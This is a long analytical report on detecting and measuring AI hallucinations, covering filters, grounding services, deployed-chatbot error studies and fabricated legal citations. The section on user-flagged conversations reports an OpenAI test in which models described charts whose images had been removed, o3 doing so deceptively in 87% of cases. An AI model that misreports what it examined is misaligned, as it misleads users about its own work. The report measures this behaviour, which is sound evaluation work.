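A developer with a collection of answers marked right or wrong can train a filter to recognise mistakes. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, then trained a modified copy of the model to predict, from the question and answer alone, which of the 8,000 answers were right. This raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.78 to 0.85. They also tried to train the model itself to abstain, but the gains varied too much between training runs to be conclusive.

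Pawar and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on a combination of token probabilities and disagreement between samples. It was the best or joint best type of method in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and within 0.05 of the best in 20. The method was consistent, but its AUROC was only 0.71 on the AA-Omniscience finance questions with GPT-5.4. By the rough conversion above, a filter with that AUROC would catch about a fifth of the errors if it blocked 5% of the right answers.

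With an open model, a developer can also train a classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally while it writes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.9 on three datasets for small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, using the best-performing layer of each model. In Li and colleagues' broader comparison, a well-known probe called SAPLMA reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering.

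Some of the highest probe scores may come from the wording of the answers rather than the model's internal state. If the wrong answers in a dataset are worded differently from the right ones, a classifier can learn the wording. *PARALLAX* (2026) tests for this by training a second classifier on the text alone. If the probe scores less than 0.05 above this text classifier, its high score may be an artefact of how the dataset was built. A developer can easily run the same test before adopting a more complicated filter.

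### Checking against documents

An evidence-checking filter can catch an error that a model repeats confidently, if documents contradict it or fail to support it. Like the grading of long answers described earlier, the filter splits the answer into claims and tests whether documents support each one, but it must finish while the user waits. It can search for relevant passages or reuse the ones the model received with the question. It then passes the answer, or deletes, rewrites or blocks the unsupported parts.

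Testing the claims used to require many calls to a large model. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a checker with 770 million parameters that matched the accuracy of GPT-4, then a leading model, at one four-hundredth of the cost. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4 create realistic, hard-to-spot factual errors. The checker learned to test every fact in a claim and to recognise support spread over several sentences.

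A program can check names, dates and amounts with even less computation. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper about a commercial product, describes one that looks for each value from the answer in the source, allows for small differences in spelling, and checks that related figures add up. The title is an overstatement, because an answer that gives last year's profit as this year's would pass the search if both figures appear in the source.

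### Commercial filters

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell filters that check whether an answer is "grounded", meaning the supplied documents support it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that scores an answer from 0 to 1 and cites the passages that support each claim. A claim with only partial support doesn't count as grounded.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a filter that scores each answer on whether the source supports it and whether it is relevant to the question. The developer sets a threshold for each score. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that the filter needs both a reference source and the user's question, so it can't check an answer given from memory alone. According to *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, also from AWS, the filter can either block a failing answer or just report it. Reporting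 is useful during a trial period, because the developer can count false alarms before the filter blocks any answers.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower mode that explains which parts of the text lack support. The developer also chooses between medical and general text, and between summaries and answers to questions. The service supports only English.

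There is much less public evidence on how well these products work. BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024) reported Amazon's claim that its filter catches more than 75% of hallucinations. That figure is old, comes from the seller and doesn't show how many right answers the filter blocks. If 10% of answers are wrong and the filter catches 75% of them, the share of shown answers that are wrong falls to 2.8% if the filter also blocks 5% of right answers, and to 3.8% if it blocks 30%. Those error rates are fairly close, even though the second filter blocks six times as many right answers.

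Microsoft's documentation gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*, by the software company Shelf, tests Microsoft's service on altered questions and answers, but one vendor's test of another's product isn't neutral evidence. Li and colleagues mention HalluMix, a benchmark that covers several products of this kind, but their own comparison covers only academic methods. A buyer should therefore measure both rates on a sample of their own answers.

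### Missing, outdated and ambiguous sources

If the search finds no relevant passage, the filter can't distinguish a false answer from a true one that the documents don't cover. Blocking every unsupported answer stops the false ones but can also discard many correct ones. Showing unsupported answers leaves users unprotected on questions the documents don't answer.

If a source is wrong, the filter lets through any answer that repeats its error. When two sources disagree, an answer that matches either one counts as supported, which is partly why the gate Hintsanen tested did so badly on conflicting sources.

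A passage can also support one answer when the question has other reasonable answers. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) start with a question about when the East India Company took control of India and a passage that gives 1611. They shorten the name in the question to "the company" and add a sentence about the Dutch East India Company. The passage still supports 1611, so a simple support check would pass that answer, but the right response is now to point out the ambiguity. They tested at least 30 models from 2025 or earlier, which handled such defects badly. When the questions came with several documents, even the best model correctly identified the reason to decline less than half the time.

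### Correcting instead of blocking

Blocking an answer frustrates users who needed one. McKay, in *Microsoft Launches New Correction Capability to Reduce AI Hallucinations*, reports that Microsoft's customers often asked what else they could do with a detected error. Microsoft's filter can now rewrite the unsupported part to match the source. In one example, a summary gives a patient's name as Kevin, and the filter changes it to Jane, the name in the source.

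Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for the current interest rate, and the chatbot answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", so the service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer drops the date and presents an old figure as current. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the service has replaced a true answer with a false one. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* notes that the feature aligns text with documents and doesn't guarantee accuracy.

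Correction can deliver more right answers than blocking, but usually more wrong ones too. In the earlier example, the filter flagged 80 wrong answers and 45 right ones. Suppose the system rewrites all 125, fixing 60 of the wrong answers and spoiling 5 of the right ones:

| What happens to flagged answers | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
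| Correct | 955 | 45 | 4.5% |

Correction gives 100 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than four times the benefit of a right one. The system could also check the rewritten answers and block any that still fail, but a second check against the same outdated source would let the interest rate through again.

Sending flagged answers to human reviewers avoids much of this trade-off but is expensive. At a million answers a month, this filter would flag 125,000. If each took three minutes to review, the work would require about 40 full-time reviewers.

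### Delay and cost

Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it. A filter that checks the whole answer has to hold it back until the model finishes, so users wait longer even if the check is fast. Google designed its checking service to respond in less than half a second so that a chatbot can use it on every answer.

To compare ten samples, a system must generate ten answers, although it can generate them at the same time to limit the delay. Semantic entropy needs up to 90 comparisons to group ten answers, because it tests each of the 45 pairs in both directions. Li and colleagues found that methods with similar AUROCs required very different amounts of computation, mainly because some had to generate extra answers. The extra answers often helped little with question answering but helped more with reasoning and programming.

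The cheapest consistency check asks the model the same question twice and abstains if the answers disagree, as in the *Nature* experiment described earlier. To save money, a developer can also run a cheap filter on every answer and an expensive one only on doubtful cases, but confident errors that pass the cheap filter never reach the expensive one.

### Two filters with the same blind spots

A second filter helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. In the original example, 20 wrong answers and 855 right ones passed the first filter. A second filter also stops 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones when tested alone. The table shows what happens if its false alarms are unrelated to the first filter's but its missed errors overlap to different degrees:

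| | Wrong answers delivered | Right answers delivered | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter only | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Second filter catches 16 of the 20 (independent) | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| Second filter catches 8 of the 20 | 12 | 812 | 1.5% |
| Second filter misses the same 20 | 20 | 812 | 2.4% |

In the last row, the second filter blocks another 43 right answers and removes no errors, so the residual rate rises slightly.

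When both filters are language models, their mistakes are likely to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Using another company's model may not solve the problem, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging pairs of responses were about as correlated across companies as within one. That paper proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes.

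Changing the type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for judging. The language models repeated nearly all of a specialised model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length, so passing doubtful cases from one type to the other helped little.

However, some evidence suggests that different models often make different errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether AI agents had met a list of requirements. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. This doesn't prove that the errors were independent, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often each model is wrong. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all the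 errors that either model made, two checkers with independent errors would overlap by about 5% if each was wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% if each was wrong 30% of the time.

A model checking its own work may also be too lenient. Muhamed and colleagues had four models write test questions, then check their own and one another's. For questions with several documents, the models approved an average of 91% of their own and 82% of one another's. The choice of checker mattered even more, as Amazon's Nova Pro approved at least 99% of every model's questions, while Claude 4 Sonnet approved between 38% and 81%.

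Combining a check for uncertainty with a check against documents is more promising than using two similar judges, because the two checks fail for different reasons. The document check can catch a misconception that the model repeats every time, and the uncertainty check can catch a guess that no document covers if the model's samples disagree. A developer can measure how much the second filter adds by running both on answers already marked right or wrong and counting how many of the errors missed by the first are caught by the second. With the figures above, 1,000 marked answers would include only 20 such errors, so a reliable estimate needs several thousand answers.

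### New models and new subjects

A filter that works well in one setting may work badly in another. These are some of Li and colleagues' AUROCs for two small open models:

| Method | Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions, Qwen3 8B | Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | Use of software tools, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction check) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
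| Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| True-or-false self-check | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

On questions, token probabilities worked better than the true-or-false check with Llama but worse with Qwen. Every method did poorly on summaries. The probe did best overall, but Li and colleagues trained it on examples from each dataset, an advantage it wouldn't have on a new subject.

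Terven and colleagues show what can happen without that advantage. They trained and calibrated their filter on TriviaQA, then used it unchanged on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. A confidence threshold of 65% should keep the error rate among released answers below 35%, and a threshold of 85% should keep it below 15%:

| Confidence threshold | Error rate should be below | Error rate on TriviaQA | Error rate on NQ-Open |
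|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| 85% | 15% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

The filter was well within both limits on TriviaQA and far outside them on NQ-Open. It still ranked NQ-Open answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its scores no longer matched the chance that an answer was right. Recalibrating on a few hundred NQ-Open answers might have fixed much of this. The grading program also exaggerated the error rates because it accepted only exact matches. In a review of 150 responses, chosen to cover different kinds of case rather than at random, 40 of the 62 that the program had marked wrong were right.

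A filter's performance can depend as much on the model as on the subject. Pawar and colleagues' finer measure of disagreement scored 0.47 on the financial summaries with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.75 with GPT-5.4. The temperature setting, which controls randomness, can also make a filter useless. On AmbigQA, their trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.70 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.46 at 1.2. But the higher temperature worked better on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

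An AUROC below 0.5 means that a method tends to give correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested SelfCheckGPT on questions about medical images. Its AUROC was 0.76 with one model and between 0.43 and 0.56 with the other four. *HalluScan* (2026) reversed some methods' scores where they tended to rate correct answers as riskier, which made those methods look considerably better. Li and colleagues may have done something similar, since none of the several hundred AUROCs in their main results is below 0.50, even though many are close to it and some should have fallen below it by chance.

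A developer can legitimately reverse a score if they base that decision on one set of answers and test the result on another. But this requires answers from the same model and subject that have already been marked right or wrong. Methods that set the threshold with a statistical guarantee also need such answers, because the guarantee holds only for questions like those used to set the threshold.

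## Error rates in systems people use

A model's error rate on a question set does not show how often people get wrong answers from a chatbot, because people ask different questions, usually with web search available, and often leave out details that a test writer would include. Measuring errors in use requires grading answers to real questions, or to questions that closely resemble them. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT conversations, and outside groups have tested chatbots on news, elections and public services.

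### OpenAI's own measurements

The error rates for ChatGPT traffic given earlier come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI gave its models prompts representative of real conversations, with web search turned on. A grading model that could also search the web then looked for major and minor errors. The same document covers SimpleQA without search, so readers can compare one upgrade, from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, on different measures:

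| What OpenAI measured | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction (derived for SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA questions answered wrongly | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| Wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Responses to ChatGPT prompts with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |

The SimpleQA results correctly suggested that gpt-5-thinking would make fewer errors, but were a poor guide to how many fewer. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-main did slightly worse than o3, with 47% wrong answers, but it did better than o3 on ChatGPT prompts, where 9.6% of its claims were wrong.

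Web search can't explain all of this, because on public sets of open-ended questions gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, both with search and without it. The choice of questions probably matters more. Most SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, and the two models answered almost the same share correctly, 54% for o3 and 55% for gpt-5-thinking. Ordinary questions tend to be about better-known subjects, on which a more careful model can avoid mistakes.

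A low rate per claim can still mean a high rate per response. If a response contains n claims and each has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − e)^n

If 1% of claims are wrong and each response contains 30 claims, 26% of responses would contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. Without that assumption, the share could range from 1%, if every error fell in a response that was wrong throughout, to 30%, if no response contained more than one error.

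OpenAI checked its grader by having people judge claims the grader had extracted. People agreed with the grader on only 75% of the claims, which is a weak basis for measuring error rates of 5% to 13%. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did. That suggests the grader wasn't too lenient, but it doesn't show how many true claims it rejected.

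OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the claims, but they were probably harder to judge than average. The grader marked at most 13% of claims wrong for any of the four models. In a typical sample, 25% disagreement would therefore mean that at least 12% of all the claims were ones the grader accepted and people rejected, which doesn't fit OpenAI's account.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on the user-flagged conversations mentioned earlier. OpenAI measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user reported. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings that allow very little reasoning.

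OpenAI warns that the rates overstate everyday errors, but choosing conversations that users flagged can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two equally good models each get 10% of questions wrong, though not the same questions, and each repeats half of its mistakes when asked again. When both are retested on the questions the old model got wrong, the old model will be wrong 50% of the time and the new one only about 10%. How much this affects Astra's results depends on how many of the flagged answers came from Sol. OpenAI could check by testing both models on conversations that Astra's users have flagged.

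Flagged conversations also leave out errors that nobody noticed, and those are the ones most likely to do harm.

Ordinary question sets don't test for some errors that occur in use, such as false claims about material the model was supposed to look at. In one test for the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI asked models about charts but removed the images. o3 responded deceptively in 87% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 9%. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI counts these responses as deception, but describing a chart that isn't there is also confabulation by the usual definition. In a similar test in 2026, with search unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

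### Elections

In October 2026, researchers working for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US nonprofit, asked seven AI services real voter questions: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's search features. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

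Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If the researchers collected equal numbers of answers from each service, the other four must have averaged about 7%. In one case, a user asked when Michigan's 4th congressional district would vote and how to take part, and Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

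Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG responded that it had compared the developer interface with the website and found similar results. The objection would matter more if the researchers had tested only the developer interface, but it is fair in general, because a company's website may add a system prompt, search and filters that an outside developer doesn't get.

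The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In IFPG's test a few months later, which also concerned the elections, 5.1% of answers across all questions had a clear factual error.

Grok, which IFPG didn't test, had the highest error rate in Forum AI's study, at nearly 52%. The other three chatbots would still average about 31%, assuming equal numbers of answers. Their error rates seem unlikely to have fallen sixfold between May and October, though the chatbots may have improved. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, which may have counted small errors that IFPG's researchers didn't consider clear errors. Anthropic asked to review Forum AI's data, and the other three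 companies did not comment.

### News and public information

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks chatbots the same questions every day. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. On many questions the chatbots were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the most sensitive topics. Their weaknesses included presenting old figures as current and applying the rules of one UK nation to all four.

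TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, gives several examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked when England last won a major football tournament, some chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days and gave 2022 on others, so a test run on a single day could have recorded either answer.

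Gemini made a subtler mistake about how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals, but the result, 12,210, still included arrivals on 1 August. Gemini reasoned incorrectly from good data, an error that a test of recalled facts would not reveal.

Full Fact asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. This repetition is good at finding inconsistent answers, but 22 questions are too few to provide an error rate for public information in general. Full Fact has separately documented mistakes about breaking news, such as Grok's false claim that police video of a crowd in London showed an anti-lockdown protest from 2020.

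The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much broader study. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organisations in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists assessed the answers, and the EBU concluded that AI routinely misrepresents news, whatever the language, country or chatbot.

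The study's headline figure was 45%. The journalists asked only about news and current affairs, and they also marked answers down for poor sourcing, so the figure is neither a confabulation rate nor an error rate for all queries. *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (Bersin, 2025) nevertheless presents it as a share of all queries.

NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sources, audits how often chatbots repeat known falsehoods. Desmarais (2025), in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, reports that the ten most popular chatbots gave false information in one in three answers. The audit built its questions around false claims, so this rate doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong overall. NewsGuard also records how often a chatbot gives no answer, which helps show whether a chatbot repeats more falsehoods only because it declines fewer questions.

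### Products that answer from documents

Companies often buy chatbots to search their own documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three such products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, as customers would receive them. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they published every answer and every grader's vote so others could check their results.

The test used one web document for each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified, with the whole collection loaded into each product. Each product answered every question three times. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. The prompts did not mention the penalty, so the test measured how cautious the products were by default.

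For 18 of the questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer, so Do Rosario and colleagues used these questions to test whether a product abstains when its documents lack the answer. They penalized any answer to these questions by 4 points, even a correct one, because the product must have drawn on the model's memory.

| | OpenAI | Google | CustomGPT.ai | GPT-5.4 without documents |
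|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% | 28.6% |
| Abstained | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Wrong (derived) | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 55.4% |
| Answered when the documents lacked the answer | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% | Not applicable |
| Score with a penalty of 4 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 | −1.93 |

The documents reduced wrong answers from more than half of all questions to 2% or 3%. A closed-book score would have been almost useless for predicting how these products performed. However, the collection contained the answers to 98% of the questions, and few company archives could match that.

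On the 18 questions without a supporting document, Google's product gave 20 wrong answers in 54 trials, OpenAI's gave 6 and CustomGPT.ai's gave 3. If a fifth of customers' questions fell outside the documents and these rates held, the share of all questions answered wrongly would rise to about 9% for Google's product, 4% for OpenAI's and 3% for CustomGPT.ai's. These estimates are rough because they depend on so few questions. Google's product might do worse with private documents, because the model's memory would rarely contain the right answer.

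The rule that penalises correct answers from memory affects the ranking. With a penalty of 9 instead of 4, Google's product fell behind CustomGPT.ai's, scoring 0.59 against 0.65. If every true answer had counted as right, Google's product would have stayed ahead, with roughly 0.70 against 0.66. The stricter rule may suit a law firm that needs every answer to come from its files better than someone who only wants the right answer.

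Do Rosario and colleagues tested the products under different conditions. They told OpenAI's and Google's products to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but didn't give CustomGPT.ai's product that instruction. It still abstained most often. Google's product ran on a model from the cheaper Flash range because access to the Pro model was limited.

The presence of sources didn't help in spotting errors. Excluding the 18 special questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Google's came with retrieved passages. In most of these cases, the product had apparently found material that was related to the question but not enough to answer it, and the model answered anyway.

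### Invented citations in court

Court decisions are some of the best records of harm from confabulation, because judges explain in public what went wrong. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was not confirmed.

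In an early and famous case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers in New York cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Penalties have since grown. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs.

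Invented citations also waste the time of opponents and judges, who have to look for cases that don't exist. Professionals sometimes cite them too. In November 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quoted a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent, which the Guardian understood came from an AI response to an internet search.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

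The fall may be real, but part of it probably comes from delays in finding cases. The quarterly figures imply that 1,406 of the cases date from before April 2026, but KIOS put Charlotin's total at "more than 1,200" on 3 April, so perhaps one or two hundred of these cases entered the database later. The drop between the second and third quarters is only 59 cases, which late additions could easily erase. The fourth quarter looks much lower but is also the least complete.

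The count is still rising over a longer period. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for all earlier years combined. A separate Canadian database shows a similar increase. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) lists 8 decisions for 2024, 104 for 2025 and 146 for January to September 2026.

### Why case counts are not rates

A count of court cases includes only errors that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many invented citations go unnoticed and that judges don't mention many of the others. Most US decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in the databases researchers use.

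The count also depends on what the collector includes. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) combines confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents. In June, Charlotin's database had 59 cases from Britain, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The gap is partly due to the different dates and probably also to different rules for inclusion.

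To turn a count of cases into an error rate, researchers also need to know how many filings used AI. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy tried to estimate this by running 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through an AI-text detector, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. The detector flagged 1% of the documents from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026. If AI use really rose that much, a modest rise in cases could mean that AI-assisted filings had become more reliable.

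However, the detector may be wrong. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study relied on a single accuracy benchmark, which didn't include legal text, and that such detectors often flag human writing. Even a correct figure for AI use would not show how many errors went undetected.

Missing information about AI use also makes it hard to compare groups. Lee classifies 64% of the British entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI, so these percentages don't show that lawyers make fewer errors per filing. Lee warns against using the figures that way.

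A controlled test avoids these problems by fixing the number of questions. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools. Those tools have probably changed a lot since, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The rates also measure how often the tools were wrong, while Charlotin's database records errors that users missed.

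A fall in one kind of error can also hide a rise in another. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes citations to cases that don't exist from citations to real cases that give the wrong page number or an inaccurate quotation. A judge can find the first kind with a simple search, but has to read the decision to find the others.

### Why the rates differ so much

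The same chatbot can score differently depending on how a tester asks the questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a study in which Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. In a separate check without answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

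They also changed one detail in some of the questions to make it false. The four leading chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions. With the false detail, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so noticing the mistake was not enough to get the answer right. People who misremember a name or a date are therefore likely to see many more errors than the scores on the original questions suggest.

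Accuracy also varies by language, largely because of search. It averaged 79.3% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% on those from the other five services. The chatbots could read Hindi well, but they often failed to find the Hindi article and used an English source on the same subject. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%. One chatbot found an English page that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%.

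Across all languages, more than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant or relied on a source that differed from the BBC's. When it found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer. Results on HalluHard were much worse, since models with search often misreported the sources they cited. Reading sources correctly was much harder there because the questions required long answers on technical subjects, while the BBC questions required only a single detail from a short article.

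A chatbot's name doesn't always identify the model that answers. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, and it switched to smaller versions once a user reached a usage limit. On ChatGPT prompts, 11.6% of the fast model's responses contained a major error, compared with 4.8% for the reasoning model. If the fast model had handled 80% of those prompts, the combined rate would have been about 10%.

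The harm from errors also depends on whether people check the answers. Which?, the British consumer group, surveyed 4,189 adults in September 2025. About half of those who used AI trusted its answers to a great or reasonable extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. One in five always or often relied on it for medical advice. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the Open Data Institute's warning that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss signs of error or trust the system more than themselves.

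Some people check a model's output in ways that don't catch its errors. The Straits Times described a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

A more accurate system can leave more errors undetected if people check its answers less often. Suppose one system gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its users check 80% of the answers and catch every error in those answers, leaving 20 undetected. A better system gets only 30 wrong, but its users trust it more and check just 20% of the answers, leaving 24 undetected.

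## Setting and tracking a target for the remaining errors

A developer who has chosen a prompt and a filter still has to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable. "Fewer than 1% hallucinations" is too vague a target, because the same system could meet or miss it depending on what the developer counts.

A pension provider might set a target that fewer than 1% of the responses that customers receive from its chatbot to questions about pension rules contain a false statement that could affect a decision. The provider must show this with 95% confidence every quarter, and the chatbot must answer at least 80% of the questions that its documents cover. This target specifies the unit counted (a response), the population of questions, the maximum rate of remaining errors, the confidence level and the minimum coverage.

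Whether a model meets an error target can depend on the unit of measurement. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models invent the names of software packages. It reports both a rate per mention, the share of package mentions that were invented, and a rate per response, the share of all responses that contained at least one invention. The share of responses in which the model declined or returned no usable code ranged from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning. Those responses mention no packages, so they lower the rate per response but don't affect the rate per mention. Leaving them out would raise GPT-5.4-mini's rate per response by nearly half.

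Without a minimum coverage, a system could meet the target by declining to answer. When Terven and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 85%, their simple filter released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions. Both were right, so the residual rate was zero. The minimum should apply only to questions the system ought to be able to answer, since a minimum for all questions would push it to answer the impossible ones too.

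### A ceiling based on costs

The ceiling should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, no answer costs A, and a wrong answer costs W on average. If a share r of the delivered answers is wrong, each delivered answer costs rW on average. Answering is better than staying silent only if rW is less than A, so the break-even residual rate is:

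r = A / W

For a single answer, this is the same rule as the confidence threshold described earlier, which equals 1 − A/W.

At the break-even rate, the system is worth no more than one that never answers, so the ceiling should be lower. A perfect system would save A on every answer, while the real one saves A − rW. To keep at least a share s of the perfect system's savings, the developer needs:

r ≤ (1 − s) × A / W

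Here are two invented cases, a museum's visitor guide and a hospital tool that doctors ask about drug doses:

| | Museum guide | Drug-dose tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of no answer (A) | 2 minutes of a visitor's time | £10 of a pharmacist's time |
| Average cost of a wrong answer (W) | 20 minutes in the wrong gallery | £10,000 |
| Break-even residual rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Ceiling that keeps 80% of the savings | 2% | 0.02% |

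The £10,000 figure is based on doctors catching most wrong doses, with one in 50 harming a patient at an average cost of £500,000. If doctors came to trust the tool and one in ten wrong doses harmed a patient, the average cost per wrong dose would rise to £50,000 and the ceiling would fall to 0.004%, even if the system itself hadn't changed.

Real cost estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which would make the ceiling wrong by the same factor. The calculation is still useful because it shows whether the ceiling should be closer to one in 50 or one in 5,000.

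### How many answers a test needs

If a system's true error rate is r, the chance that n independent answers contain no errors is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

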